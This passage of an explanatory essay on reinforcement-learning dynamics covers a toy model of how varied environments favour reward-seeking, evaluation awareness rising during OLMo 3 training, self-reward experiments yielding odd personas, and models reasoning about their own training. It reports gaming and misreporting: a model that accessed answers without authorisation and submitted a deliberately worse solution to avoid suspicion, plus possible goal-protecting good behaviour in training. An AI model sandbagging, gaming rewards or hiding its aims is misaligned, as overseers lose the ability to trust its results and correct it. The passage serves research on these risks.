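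### Variety of environments

Training on more varied levels helped the agent that ran past the coin, but it may worsen reward-seeking. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) present Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and check it on several training pipelines and models.

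*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to show how variety could be one such pressure towards reward-seeking. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about its reward in a given attempt, r its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the environment. Its average reward is

p · r + (1 − p) · l

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as r is greater than l. But the model also gets better at each environment, so l rises and reward-seeking may lose its advantage.

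A simplified version shows why variety matters. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by exp(0.1 × (r − l)). The model starts with p = 0.1 per cent and an advantage r − l of 0.3, which shrinks steadily to zero over 100 steps of practice in an environment. If all 1,000 training steps take place in one environment, the advantage is gone after the first 100, and p rises to only about 0.45 per cent. Suppose instead that the steps are divided evenly among ten environments, and that reward-seeking carries over completely from one to another while specific skills don't carry over at all. The advantage then takes all 1,000 steps to disappear, the odds grow by a factor of exp(15), about 3.3 million, and p exceeds 99.9 per cent.

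The result depends on those assumptions about transfer. If the specific skills also carried over completely, the gap would close after 100 steps in either case, and variety would make no difference. In the essay's simulations, it takes more environments for reward-seeking to prevail when it is rarer at the start. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and warns against taking the details seriously. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between environments but isn't reward-seeking. Variety should therefore favour general skills of many kinds.

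By design, the framework and the toy model both describe how often a trait occurs. The toy model is also compatible with the coin experiments. Running to the end of the level stops earning reward once the coin moves, so varying the coin's position reveals this behaviour. Pleasing the grader earns reward in every environment that has a grader, so adding more of these environments provides no training signal against it.

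### Length of training and choice of reward

Two open 32-billion-parameter Olmo models also allow a fairly clean comparison of training length, because they used the same data at every stage but one had about three more weeks of RLVR. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the extra training roughly doubled how often the model remarked that it might be under evaluation. Such remarks appeared about 1 per cent of the time in pretraining. They became much more common when the model learned to imitate example answers, almost vanished when it learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and returned with RLVR.

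More training changed the system's behaviour in a particular direction, as in the o3 run, and the type of training mattered as well as the amount. The finding fits a distributional model only loosely, because a system can notice an evaluation without acting on it.

The choice of reward can affect behaviour well outside the training tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in domains they had not trained on, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The worst-case model places no limit on behaviour in domains that training never covered. Consistent improvement in those domains therefore supports a distributional model, although benchmark averages can't rule out rare failures.

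The most varied behaviour came from an experiment whose reward placed almost no requirements on the answers. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times, using the model's own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward and giving it no criteria for them. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings of the request for a rating. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one kind wrote as a Party loyalist, and another said that its own answer deserved full marks.

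Almost any behaviour could score highly in this experiment if the model learned to rate it highly, so the set of near-optimal behaviours was very large. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but among these experiments it best supports the worst-case model's assumption that a designer may not be able to predict which near-optimal behaviour will emerge.

### Models that reason about their own training

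So far the training process has selected the behaviour. A model that understands how training works might influence the selection itself.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report signs of this in GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. While reading transcripts of standard evaluations, they noticed that the model occasionally considers how its actions might shape future models. For example, it may reason that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and take this into account when deciding what to do. They had not tried to produce such reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

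In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect misaligned goals in the same way, by behaving well in training so that its goals survive. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about evaluations during reinforcement learning. They do not treat the final model as enough evidence, and they call for researchers to look for the pattern throughout training.

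Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model's stated concern was about being detected rather than about the next training update.

GLM-5.3 reasons this way only occasionally, and the Claude Mythos case is a single episode, so neither case shows whether the worst-case model or a distributional one fits better.

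They do give reason to doubt an assumption that both models share, that the agent cares only about the current reward. A system that also cares about its next update is more like a worker who expects the employer to rewrite the contract after seeing this month's results. To influence the later terms, it might accept a lower reward now, which would look like an ordinary shortfall, or it might take the highest reward, in which case the designer would measure no shortfall.

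A system that deliberately tries to maximise its reward may still fall far short, because it can misjudge what training rewards. In its work on models that reason about evaluations, OpenAI describes how a model may recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. By the end of capabilities-focused training, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.
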